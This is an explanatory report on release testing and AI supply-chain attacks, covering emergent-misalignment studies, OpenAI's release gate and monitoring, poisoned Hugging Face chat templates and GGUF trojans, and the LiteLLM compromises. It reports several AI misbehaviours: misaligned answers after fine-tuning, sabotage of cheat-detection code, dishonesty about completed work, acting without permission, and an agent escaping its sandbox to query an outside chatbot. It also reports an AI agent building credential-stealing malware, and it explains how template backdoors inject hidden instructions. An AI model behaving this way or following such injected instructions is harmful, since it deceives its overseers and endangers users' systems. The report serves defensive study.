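Research published two months before the GPT-4o update gives a reason to rerun more than the tests related to an update's intended change, although running only those would cost less. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw that it doesn't mention. They then asked the model about matters unrelated to programming.

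On eight questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as suggesting that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. The questions were chosen to show the effect, which was weaker on a broader set, but the control experiments make it hard to dismiss. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the same kind of code produced no broad misalignment. The model's wider behaviour apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, which a reviewer who checked only the code would miss. In another version, the researchers added a trigger to the training examples, and the misalignment appeared almost only when the trigger was present.

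Other groups have reproduced the effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues used bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. They obtained misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and found the effect in models with as few as 500 million parameters. The original work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported misaligned responses in as many as 50% of cases. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples could largely restore a model's behaviour.

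Reinforcement learning can have similar side effects, which brings the research closer to OpenAI's case. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it on real programming tasks. Once it had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved elsewhere. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent, so a gate that tested only chat would have passed it.

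Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, traced part of this weakness to safety training that mainly changes the first few words of an answer. If later training disturbs those words, the model may give a harmful answer it would otherwise have refused. In *GRP-Obliteration* (2026), Russinovich, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft deliberately removed the safeguards of 15 models by training each on a single prompt, a request for a fake news article that could cause panic. One model's compliance with harmful requests rose from 13% to 93%, across many categories that the prompt did not mention.

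These experiments show that an owner can't tell everything a change will affect from the subject of its training data, though none shows that the GPT-4o update went wrong through the same mechanism. If the insurer fine-tunes a model to write better letters, it should also retest how the model handles payments, mistaken customers and harmful requests.

### Release decisions since 2025

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. Before April 2025, it had used its measurements of deception mostly to track progress. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, give expert trials more weight and, in some cases, run an additional trial with volunteers.

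In September 2026, deception helped block the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times using outside tools even where that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). She also said that it had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

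This time, higher capability did not outweigh a decline in particular behaviours. The case provides less evidence about whether OpenAI's tests are now broad enough, because Astra failed on behaviours the company already measured, whereas the 2025 fault involved one it did not. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed does not necessarily remove the underlying problem, and argued that such decisions need independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that tests of a single agent can't always predict how a group of agents will behave.

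OpenAI described its current safety review process in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. A model now passes through research, staff use and public release, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026, in Japanese). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. Staff use is much riskier because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's own source code. Before that stage, the company tests for specific failures, such as getting around security limits, and replays records of internal programming work to see how the new model tends to act. Before public release, it runs more tests, adds outside testers for its most capable models and examines warnings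 from monitoring during staff use.

Unlike the 2025 gate, the staff stage provides a record of long, realistic tasks before the public gets the model. But employees are not typical users. A programmer at OpenAI may never ask for the kind of personal advice that made sycophancy dangerous. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, a problem that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses as "eval-awareness".

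On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 gradually and approve access customer by customer, according to Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*. Selecting customers can keep a powerful model away from likely attackers, but it gives a poorer picture of ordinary use than a random sample does.

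OpenAI can now also stop a model faster, at least in research. A central system halts the output of research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. The response was much slower on 20 September 2026, when an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours more. Replacing a public model takes even longer, because millions of people need a working substitute.

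### The price of a slower gate

Stricter release checks delay good updates along with bad ones. ChatGPT users did not get the better writing that GPT-6.1 Astra offered, and the 2025 rollback withdrew every change in the update, including any that worked well. Smaller updates make the loss of good changes less likely, but each one needs its own full round of tests.

Delay does the most harm when an update fixes a security flaw. Suppose a prompt injection weakness costs the insurer an average of €1,000 a day, and a new model version closes it. A quick check takes one day and a full gate takes ten. The insurer estimates that releasing after only the quick check carries a 5% chance of a €100,000 regression, which the full gate would catch. The full gate therefore saves an expected €5,000 but leaves the weakness open for nine more days, which costs €9,000, so releasing early is cheaper. Waiting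 would be cheaper if the weakness cost less than about €556 a day. A rollback involves the same trade-off, because the older version may bring back a flaw that the newer one had fixed.

The insurer can often avoid this choice by containing the flaw outside the model. It could suspend automatic payments or block the affected document source within an hour, then put the new version through the full gate. OpenAI's Sunday-night change to the system prompt was a similar stopgap, made before the full rollback was ready. But a new prompt also changes a model's behaviour in ways its author may not foresee, so even an emergency edit needs a quick replay of old cases, including those where the right answer is to disagree with the customer. For planned changes, some regulators allow another shortcut by approving them in advance.

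## Model files on Hugging Face that were activated after upload

OpenAI could withdraw its faulty update because ChatGPT runs on servers the company controls. The publisher of an open model can't recall copies that platform owners have downloaded, and a later download under the same name may be a different file. In November 2026, someone exploited this second weakness on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They uploaded two working models, then replaced a small part of each a few days later to lead users towards malware.

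### What comes with the weights

A downloaded model includes its weights, tokenizer settings, a description of its architecture, usually a chat template, and sometimes extra program code. An attacker can use the storage format, the code or the template.

Many older models use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file holds the steps for rebuilding those objects, which can include running any program, so loading the file can infect a machine. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a supposed language model that contained no weights, only 10.2 KB of pickle that gave the attacker remote control. It stayed online for three days and had 108 downloads. Hugging Face's scanners either reported no issue or had not finished scanning. heise online's *Hugging Face* covers other malicious models that opened the same kind of remote connection.

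Some models need Python code that the standard libraries lack, so a setting called trust_remote_code lets the loading library run code from the model's repository. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the security company JFrog reported on 24 November 2026. An AI agent had published a fake Llama model whose code stole credentials before the library read any weights. The agent tested it on its own machine and leaked its own keys. Five hours later, the same account published a "model" with no weights, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

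A chat template can do harm without running anything outside the model. This small program, usually written in Jinja2, runs before every answer and combines the system prompt, the user's messages and the earlier answers into the text the model reads. If an attacker adds a sentence to the template, the model receives it as an instruction, and the user never sees it in the chat window.

Let m be a conversation, T(m) the text that the original template produces, τ a trigger phrase and π the attacker's instruction. A poisoned template T′ then works like this:

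T′(m) = π + T(m) if the user's latest message contains τ

T′(m) = T(m) otherwise

Without the trigger phrase, the clean and poisoned templates produce identical text, so a test that lacks the phrase can't tell them apart. Backdoors learned from poisoned data are also hidden until triggered, but a reviewer can read a poisoned template, while nobody can read a backdoor stored in the model's weights.

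### How reliably a poisoned template works

Pillar Security, a company that studies attacks on AI systems, described poisoned chat templates in July 2025. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how well such templates work on 18 models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They asked each model 500 factual questions under each of four conditions, with a clean or a poisoned template and with or without the trigger "please answer precisely". The poisoned template contained an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers.

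With the clean template and no trigger, the models averaged 90% accuracy. Using only the trigger or only the poisoned template changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average, but using both cut it to 15%. The wrong answers sounded confident. For example, one model said that Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

In another test, the template contained an instruction to include the attacker's web address in answers. Models did so 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment and 67% when it was encoded. Fogel and colleagues repeated their tests with three of the models on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model. The success rate changed by less than 5% on average. Switching engines is no defence because every engine runs the template before the model receives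 any text.

The attack also worked on agents. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, it made Mistral-8B carry out the attacker's task in 61% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 69%. Qwen3-8B carried it out in only 19%, mostly because it lost track of the instruction or ran out of space while reasoning, so its low rate is weak evidence that it is safe. Defences against prompt injection hardly helped because they check documents and tool results for instructions, while a template adds its instruction elsewhere. On a different benchmark, one defence cut Mistral-8B's rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

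Models that followed instructions more faithfully were also easier to exploit, although the study does not show that one causes the other. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack that also leaves the weights unchanged.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and later removed them. A security scan of one of the models finished without raising a warning. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and LM Studio, a program for running models on a personal computer, but neither had committed to a fix by the time the study appeared.

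### A hidden program and a later switch

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) showed that attackers had begun to use the method. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. All five were in GGUF, a format that packs the weights, settings and chat template into a single file. People often use it to run compressed models on their own computers.

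An account called timdedid had published three identical copies of a small model, aimed at users whose AI agents can run commands. When a message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

An account called Mir2k added a Windows trojan to GGUF model files. The trojan steals saved passwords and lets the attacker control the computer. The start of a GGUF file lists where each tensor, or block of weights, begins and ends, and inference engines ignore everything after the last tensor. Mir2k put the trojan there, where it did nothing until someone started it. Days later, Mir2k changed the templates so that the models began every answer with a command. A user who copied and ran that command would unpack and start the trojan.

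The table combines Düzgün's account with dates and counts from Cornelißen's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) and Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026).

| November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Sunday 22 | Mir2k creates 14 repositories, 12 of them empty and named after expected models, and uploads a model with the trojan and a clean template |
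| Tuesday 24 | Mir2k uploads a second model of the same kind |
| Thursday 26 | Mir2k replaces both templates, twice; Malspark scans the site |
| Friday 27 | Düzgün publishes the findings |
| Saturday 28 | Hugging Face has disabled all five repositories; the download count has reached 2,807 |
| Sunday 29 | A copy of one timdedid model is still available on Ollama, another site for sharing models |

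Five malicious models in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. If we count only the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Faisal reports, the rate is about one in 45,000. The true number of malicious models may be higher. Malspark looked for suspicious templates and hidden bytes, so it could not have found a backdoor in the weights, and it might have missed a well-disguised template.

### Why earlier checks missed it

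Anyone who read a Mir2k template before 26 November would have found nothing wrong. If they recorded their approval under the model's name, that approval then applied to a file they had never seen.

The trojan was in the files from the first day, but it was hard for virus scanners to recognise. In one model, Mir2k had added half a megabyte of filler after the program, which hid it from scanners that read only the last few kilobytes. In the other, compression had removed the patterns that scanners look for. The files may also have been too large to scan. Cornelißen notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 GB, and a model with 9 billion parameters, like one of Mir2k's, takes up about 4.5 GB even at four bits per weight.

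A check of the file's structure would have worked on the first day, because it doesn't need to recognise the program:

unexplained bytes = file size − end of the last tensor

In an ordinary GGUF file, the result is zero or a little padding. In Mir2k's uncompressed file, it was about 12 million.

### Downloads, victims and leftover copies

The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's headline is Hugging Face's count of downloads, not people, as Düzgün notes in the article. A person or an automated test may download the same model several times. The two Mir2k models accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Loading them was not enough to infect a computer, because the user also had to run the printed command on Windows, and the early downloads did not yet print it. The other 482 downloads could lead to an infection only if an agent had permission to run commands and then followed the fake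 instruction. Nobody knows how many machines the attackers infected.

Attackers can also inflate download counts. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in May 2026 a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the download count was probably artificial. A high count is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe and a poor measure of harm.

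The count can also be too low. If a company downloads a file once and copies it to 50 laptops, Hugging Face records one download. Düzgün's statement that the number of affected users can't exceed the number of downloads is true only if nobody passes the files on.

The takedown stopped new downloads from Hugging Face but did not remove copies users had already downloaded, including the early Mir2k files that contain the trojan without the command. On 29 November, Cornelißen found that the file on Ollama had the same hash as a malicious file in Düzgün's analysis. Ollama's page showed 173 downloads. Searching by hash can find such copies even if they have been renamed, but only in the places someone searches.

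### Warnings that don't reach the code

The November models were new, and no public warning existed until Düzgün published one. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), a study from Adelaide University, examines what happens once a warning exists. The researchers searched public code on GitHub, and other places where models spread, for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged in a public database by January 2026.

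| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that produce software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models with 22,963 downloads |
| Web applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

One flagged model, a text sentiment classifier, appeared 594 times in 449 repositories. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format.

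The researchers then studied how developers load flagged models in 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They turned each file into a graph of its operations and data flows, and searched for the most frequent structures around a flagged model's name. Removing duplicates left 195 patterns. In some, the code passed the name straight to a loading function. In others, it first stored the name in a variable or passed it through another function. Some code loaded the model only under certain conditions, which it used for purposes such as choosing a model or checking for a saved copy. No pattern included a check of the model's hash, signature or origin.

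Nguyen and colleagues also found 553 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its reported weakness, without the relevant protection. Of these, 533 involved unsafe file formats such as pickle. The loading function offered no protection in 272 of the 533, and the developer had left out or disabled an available protection in the other 261. Some of the 261 may be harmless, because leaving out a setting is dangerous only if the installed version of the library has an unsafe default.

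"Flagged" means that an automatic scanner attached a warning, not that someone confirmed an attack. The model with the most references (976) is one that Hugging Face itself publishes for testing software. A model's name in public code doesn't prove that anyone runs it. The study has no comparison group of unflagged models, so readers can't tell from the 22.1% whether warnings put developers off. The search for patterns kept only frequent ones, so it would miss rare checks. It would also miss checks that a company makes elsewhere, such as when a file enters its network. However, the study could not cover private code or names that a program assembles as it runs, so the real exposure may be larger.

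Despite these limits, the study gives good reason to doubt that people who load a model will see a warning on its page. Nguyen and colleagues found no mature tools that alert developers to known flaws in models, as existing tools do for software libraries.

### What would have stopped the November attack

| Remedy | Mir2k's models | timdedid's models |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning a version that someone reviewed before 26 November | Yes, but the inactive trojan stays on disk | No, unless the reviewer read the template |
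| Accepting only safetensors files | In part: the trojan has no hiding place, but the template still works | No |
| Requiring any valid signature | No | No |
| Requiring the original developer's signature | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping a bill of materials | No, but it helps find copies | No, but it helps find copies |
| Private registry with a virus scan | Probably not | Probably not |
| Private registry that checks file structure and templates | Yes | Yes |
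| Using only approved templates | Yes | Yes |

The safetensors format stores weights without executable code. It protects against pickle attacks, and its loader rejects a file with extra bytes at the end. But a safetensors model keeps its template in a separate file, which an attacker can poison just as easily. Mir2k could have changed the command to fetch the trojan from a website. The format also doesn't protect against custom code that the user allows to run.

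OpenSSF's Model Signing project computes a hash of every file in a model and signs the list of hashes, so changing a template invalidates the signature just as changing the weights does. But Mir2k could have signed the new version with its own key. A rule that accepts only the original developer's signature would have blocked all five models. It would also block most GGUF files, because developers usually publish full-size weights and leave volunteers to make the compressed versions. The rule also fails if attackers take over the developer's release pipeline.

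Adoption of model signing was still low in 2026, at least for GGUF files, which according to Fogel and colleagues circulate without signatures or records of how they were made. The Adelaide study suggests a further problem, because a signature is useless if the code that loads the model never checks it.

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software that a system uses. With a list that included hashes, the insurer from the introduction could have checked it against Düzgün's on 27 November and found any affected machine within minutes. Fine-tuning changes the hash, so the list must also name the model each derivative came from. Nguyen and colleagues consider such lists immature as security records and propose adding machine-readable warnings that pass from a model to its derivatives.

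Cornelißen recommends that a company keep a private registry of approved models, let its servers load models only from there, and check every new version. An ordinary virus scan would probably not have been enough, since ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs raised no alert on the live files. The registry should also rescan its stored files whenever researchers publish new detection rules, as Düzgün did. However, a bad file that passes the checks reaches every team in the company through the registry.

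The most direct defence against the attacks in both accounts is to control the template. Fogel and colleagues suggest comparing it with the original developer's version, but warn that this would cause constant false alarms because many companies make legitimate changes. The insurer can avoid most of these alarms by keeping a list of hashes for every template it has approved, including its own, and reviewing any new one by hand. The work is manageable, since Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 different templates in more than 1.8 million GGUF files. The insurer needs to check the template in the downloaded file, because Pillar Security warns that an attacker can make the repository's page show a clean one. It can also set its servers to ignore the built-in template and use an approved copy.

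### The cost of standing still

Suppose the insurer wants to run a model on its own servers to read medical reports, and an engineer approves Mir2k's first model on 25 November. If the servers load the model by name, a machine that joins the cluster on 27 November will get the poisoned template. If the engineer has pinned the file's hash, the new machine will reject the changed file. But if the engineer first downloads the model on 27 November and pins its hash without reading the template, every server will load the poisoned version.

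Until someone reviews the new version, pinning also keeps out good changes, such as a fix for a badly formatted template that worsens the model's answers. A fixed waiting period adds to the delay. If the insurer had accepted only versions that had been public for seven days, it would have avoided Mir2k's poisoned templates, which were online for about two days. It would only just have avoided the timdedid models, which appeared on 21 and 22 November. The wait works only if someone else examines the files in the meantime.

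The insurer can shorten the review by recording separate hashes for the weights and the template. Correcting one line of the template in a GGUF file changes the hash of the whole file, so a single hash can't show whether the publisher also replaced the weights. If only the template has changed, an engineer can compare it with the approved version line by line. The backdoor in Fogel and colleagues' experiments added fewer than ten lines, which are easy to miss in a template of several hundred lines but stand out in such a comparison. As with an edited system prompt, the insurer should also replay its old cases before it pins the new version.

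## The two LiteLLM supply-chain compromises of 2026

In March 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway. In October, attackers gained control of the developer's own release pipeline. Requiring the original developer's signature on updates does not help in that situation. Both times, people who installed what looked like a routine update got a program that stole passwords and keys.

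### Why attackers want an AI gateway

An AI gateway is software that routes requests to several model providers and holds the keys used to access them. Providers expect different request formats, so LiteLLM accepts requests in OpenAI's format and translates them for more than 100 language models, according to Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026). Developers can build it into a program as a Python library, or a company can run it as a shared proxy server that also logs requests and enforces budgets.

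Suppose the insurer from the introduction has twelve applications that use three providers. Without a gateway, each application needs copies of up to three provider keys, so there may be 36 copies to protect. With a gateway, the three keys are stored in one database, and each application gets a substitute key that works only at the gateway. An administrator can cut off one application without disturbing the others.

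However, anyone who breaks into the gateway's server can take all three provider keys. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* points out that attackers can get these keys without breaching the providers. An intruder may also be able to read the requests passing through the gateway, which at the insurer include customers' claims.

LiteLLM's popularity adds to its appeal to attackers. Wiz found it in 36% of cloud environments. Developers usually install it 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for Python software, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* on the March attack.

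### March: a security scanner exposes the publishing token

LiteLLM's build process ran Trivy, an Aqua Security tool that scans software for security problems. A criminal group called TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy, so the scanning step ran the attackers' code.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), named three weaknesses that let this happen. LiteLLM had not pinned the Trivy scanner to a fixed version, all build steps shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases. The compromised scanner could therefore read the PyPI token. On 24 March, the attackers used the token to upload versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 to PyPI, without changing LiteLLM's main source code or using its release pipeline.

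Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the proxy server. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python reads whenever it starts, so the malware could run even in programs that never used LiteLLM. The code looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reported that the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI, which could see the uploads and downloads, measured 2 hours and 32 minutes. The first report came after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI took another 1 hour and 12 minutes to block the files. By then, users had downloaded them more than 119,000 times.

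That is about 780 downloads a minute, compared with the usual rate of about 1,700 for all versions. PyPI concluded that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were unpinned and took the newest version. The estimate assumes that demand was normal that day.

The malware also disrupted the systems it infected, and it might have gone undetected for longer if it hadn't. Trend Micro describes production systems failing as runaway processes used up their processors and memory, with error messages that pointed engineers to LiteLLM.

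Users who had pinned version 1.82.6 or earlier were safe. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the program with everything it needs to run, were also safe because LiteLLM built the image from a fixed list of versions. Others may have received the malware without choosing LiteLLM, because another library installed it for them.

In August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Australian police later charged two alleged members of TeamPCP.

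### Repairs after March

LiteLLM replaced the affected credentials, paused releases and rebuilt its pipeline. The first version from the new pipeline, 1.83.0, appeared on 30 March.

| Weakness in March | Repair made or planned |
|---|---|
| All build steps shared one environment | Separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing |
| The environment held long-lived publishing credentials | Short-lived credentials, using trusted publishing for PyPI |
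| The build used an unpinned version of Trivy | Pinned tools and a waiting period before upgrades |
| Users had no easy way to check who had published a release | Signed Docker images |

Trusted publishing removes the need for a long-lived token like the one the March attackers stole. The project's maintainers first tell PyPI which repository and automated workflow may publish its releases. When that workflow runs, GitHub, which hosts the code, confirms the workflow's identity. PyPI checks this against the registered details and issues a token that soon expires. Publishing this way can also create a signed record of the workflow used, which makes a file uploaded another way easier to spot.

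These repairs address the March attack well, because a compromised scanner running in its own environment would have had no publishing token to steal. But trusted publishing and signing both assume that the developer controls the release pipeline.

### October: an old key leads to a new release

LiteLLM's early updates on the October attack contained mistakes. The company corrected them two days after the malicious release, when *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traced the attack to an error in May.

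On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file containing a master key into a public code repository. The key gave access to the company's own installation of the LiteLLM Agent Platform, an experimental tool whose AI agents propose code changes on GitHub. Staff quickly noticed, overwrote the file and noted that the exposed keys needed to be revoked, but did not revoke the master key. Anyone who had copied the file could still use that key 136 days later.

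On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token that its agents used. The agents only needed to propose changes, but the token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and carried the owner's full permissions. GitHub had issued it after the owner passed two-factor authentication, so using it didn't trigger the extra login checks that normally protect sensitive settings.

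The attacker then added workflows to internal repositories to send out any secrets available to automated jobs. Through these workflows, the attacker obtained the tokens of two engineers with maintainer rights and access to other internal systems, where the attacker looked mainly for keys to AI providers. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, also dates such workflows to 11 days before the malicious release.

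Next, the attacker tried to make LiteLLM's release repository fetch its source code from a different repository. Strict approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. According to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), the pipeline then took its code from "Berri-AI/litellm", whose name differs from the original "BerriAI/litellm" by one hyphen.

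Publishing normally required an authorised engineer to start the release and an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office to approve it. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily allowed any two engineers to start and approve a release so that it could publish fixes more often. On 21 October, the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. The pipeline then built, signed and published version 1.107.0.

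Park (2026), in *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (in Korean), gives the times for each site:

| Site | Malicious version available (UTC) | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | 11:40–13:23 | 1 h 43 min |
| GitHub's container registry | 11:47–13:51 | 2 h 4 min |
| Docker Hub | 11:47–14:20 | 2 h 33 min |

LiteLLM learned of the release shortly before 13:00 UTC (6 a.m. in California). Wang says the Docker images took longer to remove because the company had to wake the people with access to that registry.

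The official Docker images had been safe in March, but this time they contained the malware. It also reached users who pulled the images labelled "latest" or "main-stable", because LiteLLM moves those labels from one version to the next. A company that had switched from PyPI to the official images after March would have been protected only if it had also pinned an exact image.

### What the attacker took, and from whom

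Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found three files added to the release. Python loads two of them every time it starts, so even running pip, the usual tool for installing and removing Python packages, would set off the malware.

One part of the malware collected cloud credentials, browser passwords, tokens for AI tools and, where it could reach the gateway's database, the provider keys stored there. Another part was a backdoor that repeated the theft every hour, then downloaded and ran new code from the attacker's server. Park reports that the backdoor worked only on Linux and macOS.

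The security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The number of infected machines is unknown. Park notes that the download count includes copies made by mirror sites and automated build systems. It also leaves out the Docker images, because it is based on PyPI data.

There is evidence that, about four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use. Wiz linked this to "LLMjacking", in which criminals run AI services on other people's accounts and leave the owners with the bill. But when Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

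Victims may never learn exactly what they lost, because the malware encrypted the data before sending it. Even a company that had recorded its network traffic could not read the stolen data. LiteLLM therefore told anyone who had installed the compromised version on an internet-connected machine to assume their credentials had been stolen.

The insurer would have to remove the package and, with more effort, replace its three provider keys, the substitute keys for all twelve applications, the database password and any other secret the server could reach. A firewall that let the gateway contact only its own database and the three providers would have blocked this malware's uploads and its hourly request for instructions. Other malware could get around that rule by sending data through an address the firewall allows.

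### Why a malicious release had a valid signature

To sign a file f, the pipeline computes its hash H(f) and applies a private key s. Users check the result, σ, with the matching public key p:

σ = Sign(s, H(f))

Verify(p, H(f), σ) = true

The signature check uses only the file and the keys, so it does not show where the source code came from. In October, LiteLLM's genuine pipeline fetched the attacker's code, built it and signed the result, so the signature was valid. LiteLLM had advised users to take the public key from a fixed version of its repository, which prevents an attacker from substituting another key but could not help when the pipeline signed the attacker's code with LiteLLM's own key.

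Provenance can fill this gap if it records the right facts and someone checks them. SLSA, the provenance specification described in the introduction, has three build levels. Level 1 requires a record of how the file was built. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. Level 3 adds protections that prevent builds from influencing one another and their steps from accessing the signing key.

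None of the levels covers the safety of the source code, so users need a rule to compare with the record. For LiteLLM, they could accept a release only if all of these hold:

- The signature is valid.
- The source code came from BerriAI/litellm.
- The exact version of that code is on the main branch, where LiteLLM reviews changes.

The record must name the repository that supplied the code. LiteLLM kept its release instructions in a separate repository, so a record naming only that repository would have looked normal. A public log of releases would also have listed version 1.107.0 as an ordinary release.

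Singh compared the published package with LiteLLM's public code and found that it didn't match the source labelled v1.107.0. It matched a slightly later version, apart from five edited files and an added folder containing the malware. One of the edits was the line that added the folder. The other four were harmless and also appeared in a legitimate earlier release, 1.106.2. A rule requiring an exact match would have stopped the attack, but it would also have rejected 1.106.2. LiteLLM would have to make its normal releases match their public source before such a rule could be used.

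### Where a control could have stopped the attack

| Step in October | Control that could have stopped it | Limit of the control |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker uses the master key exposed in May | Revoking the key | Someone has to confirm that the old key no longer works |
| The attacker takes the owner's token from the agent platform | A token that can only propose changes in selected repositories | The attacker could still propose malicious changes |
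| The attacker switches off the approval rules | An approval that an owner account cannot switch off | It can delay urgent fixes |
| The pipeline builds from another repository | A provenance rule that checks the source repository | The attacker could put malicious code in the real repository |
| Two stolen tokens start and approve the release | Threshold signing with separately stored keys | Signers have to check what they sign |
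| Users install the new version | Pinning by hash and a waiting period | Security fixes also arrive later |

Revoking the master key would have been the easiest of these controls. LiteLLM's staff had identified the key as exposed but did not revoke it. A simple remedy is to keep an incident open until someone has tested every exposed key and confirmed that it no longer works.

Limiting the token would have helped even if staff had forgotten the key. The attacker could have proposed code changes, but a reviewer could have rejected them. Separate accounts for automated tools also make such limits easier to set, because a tool doesn't inherit the permissions of the person who installed it.

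The relaxed approval rule probably mattered less than its timing suggests. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove the rule. LiteLLM believes the attacker used tokens from separate engineers to avoid suspicious entries in the logs. Keeping the rule would have forced the attacker to make one more visible change, which might have raised an alarm, though staff may not have noticed it because the release went out at 4:40 a.m. in California.

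The approval can stop someone with the owner's token only if it depends on something that GitHub's settings can't change. For example, the office device could hold the signing key, and users' software could reject any release not signed with that key. Then, even after switching off every rule on GitHub, the attacker could not have produced a release that users' software accepted.

The Update Framework, an open specification for secure software updates, can divide this power among several people. A file on each user's machine lists the keys that may sign releases and how many of them must sign. Changing the list also requires a set number of signatures. If any three of five keys are enough, and an attacker has an independent 5% chance of stealing each one, the probability of getting at least three is

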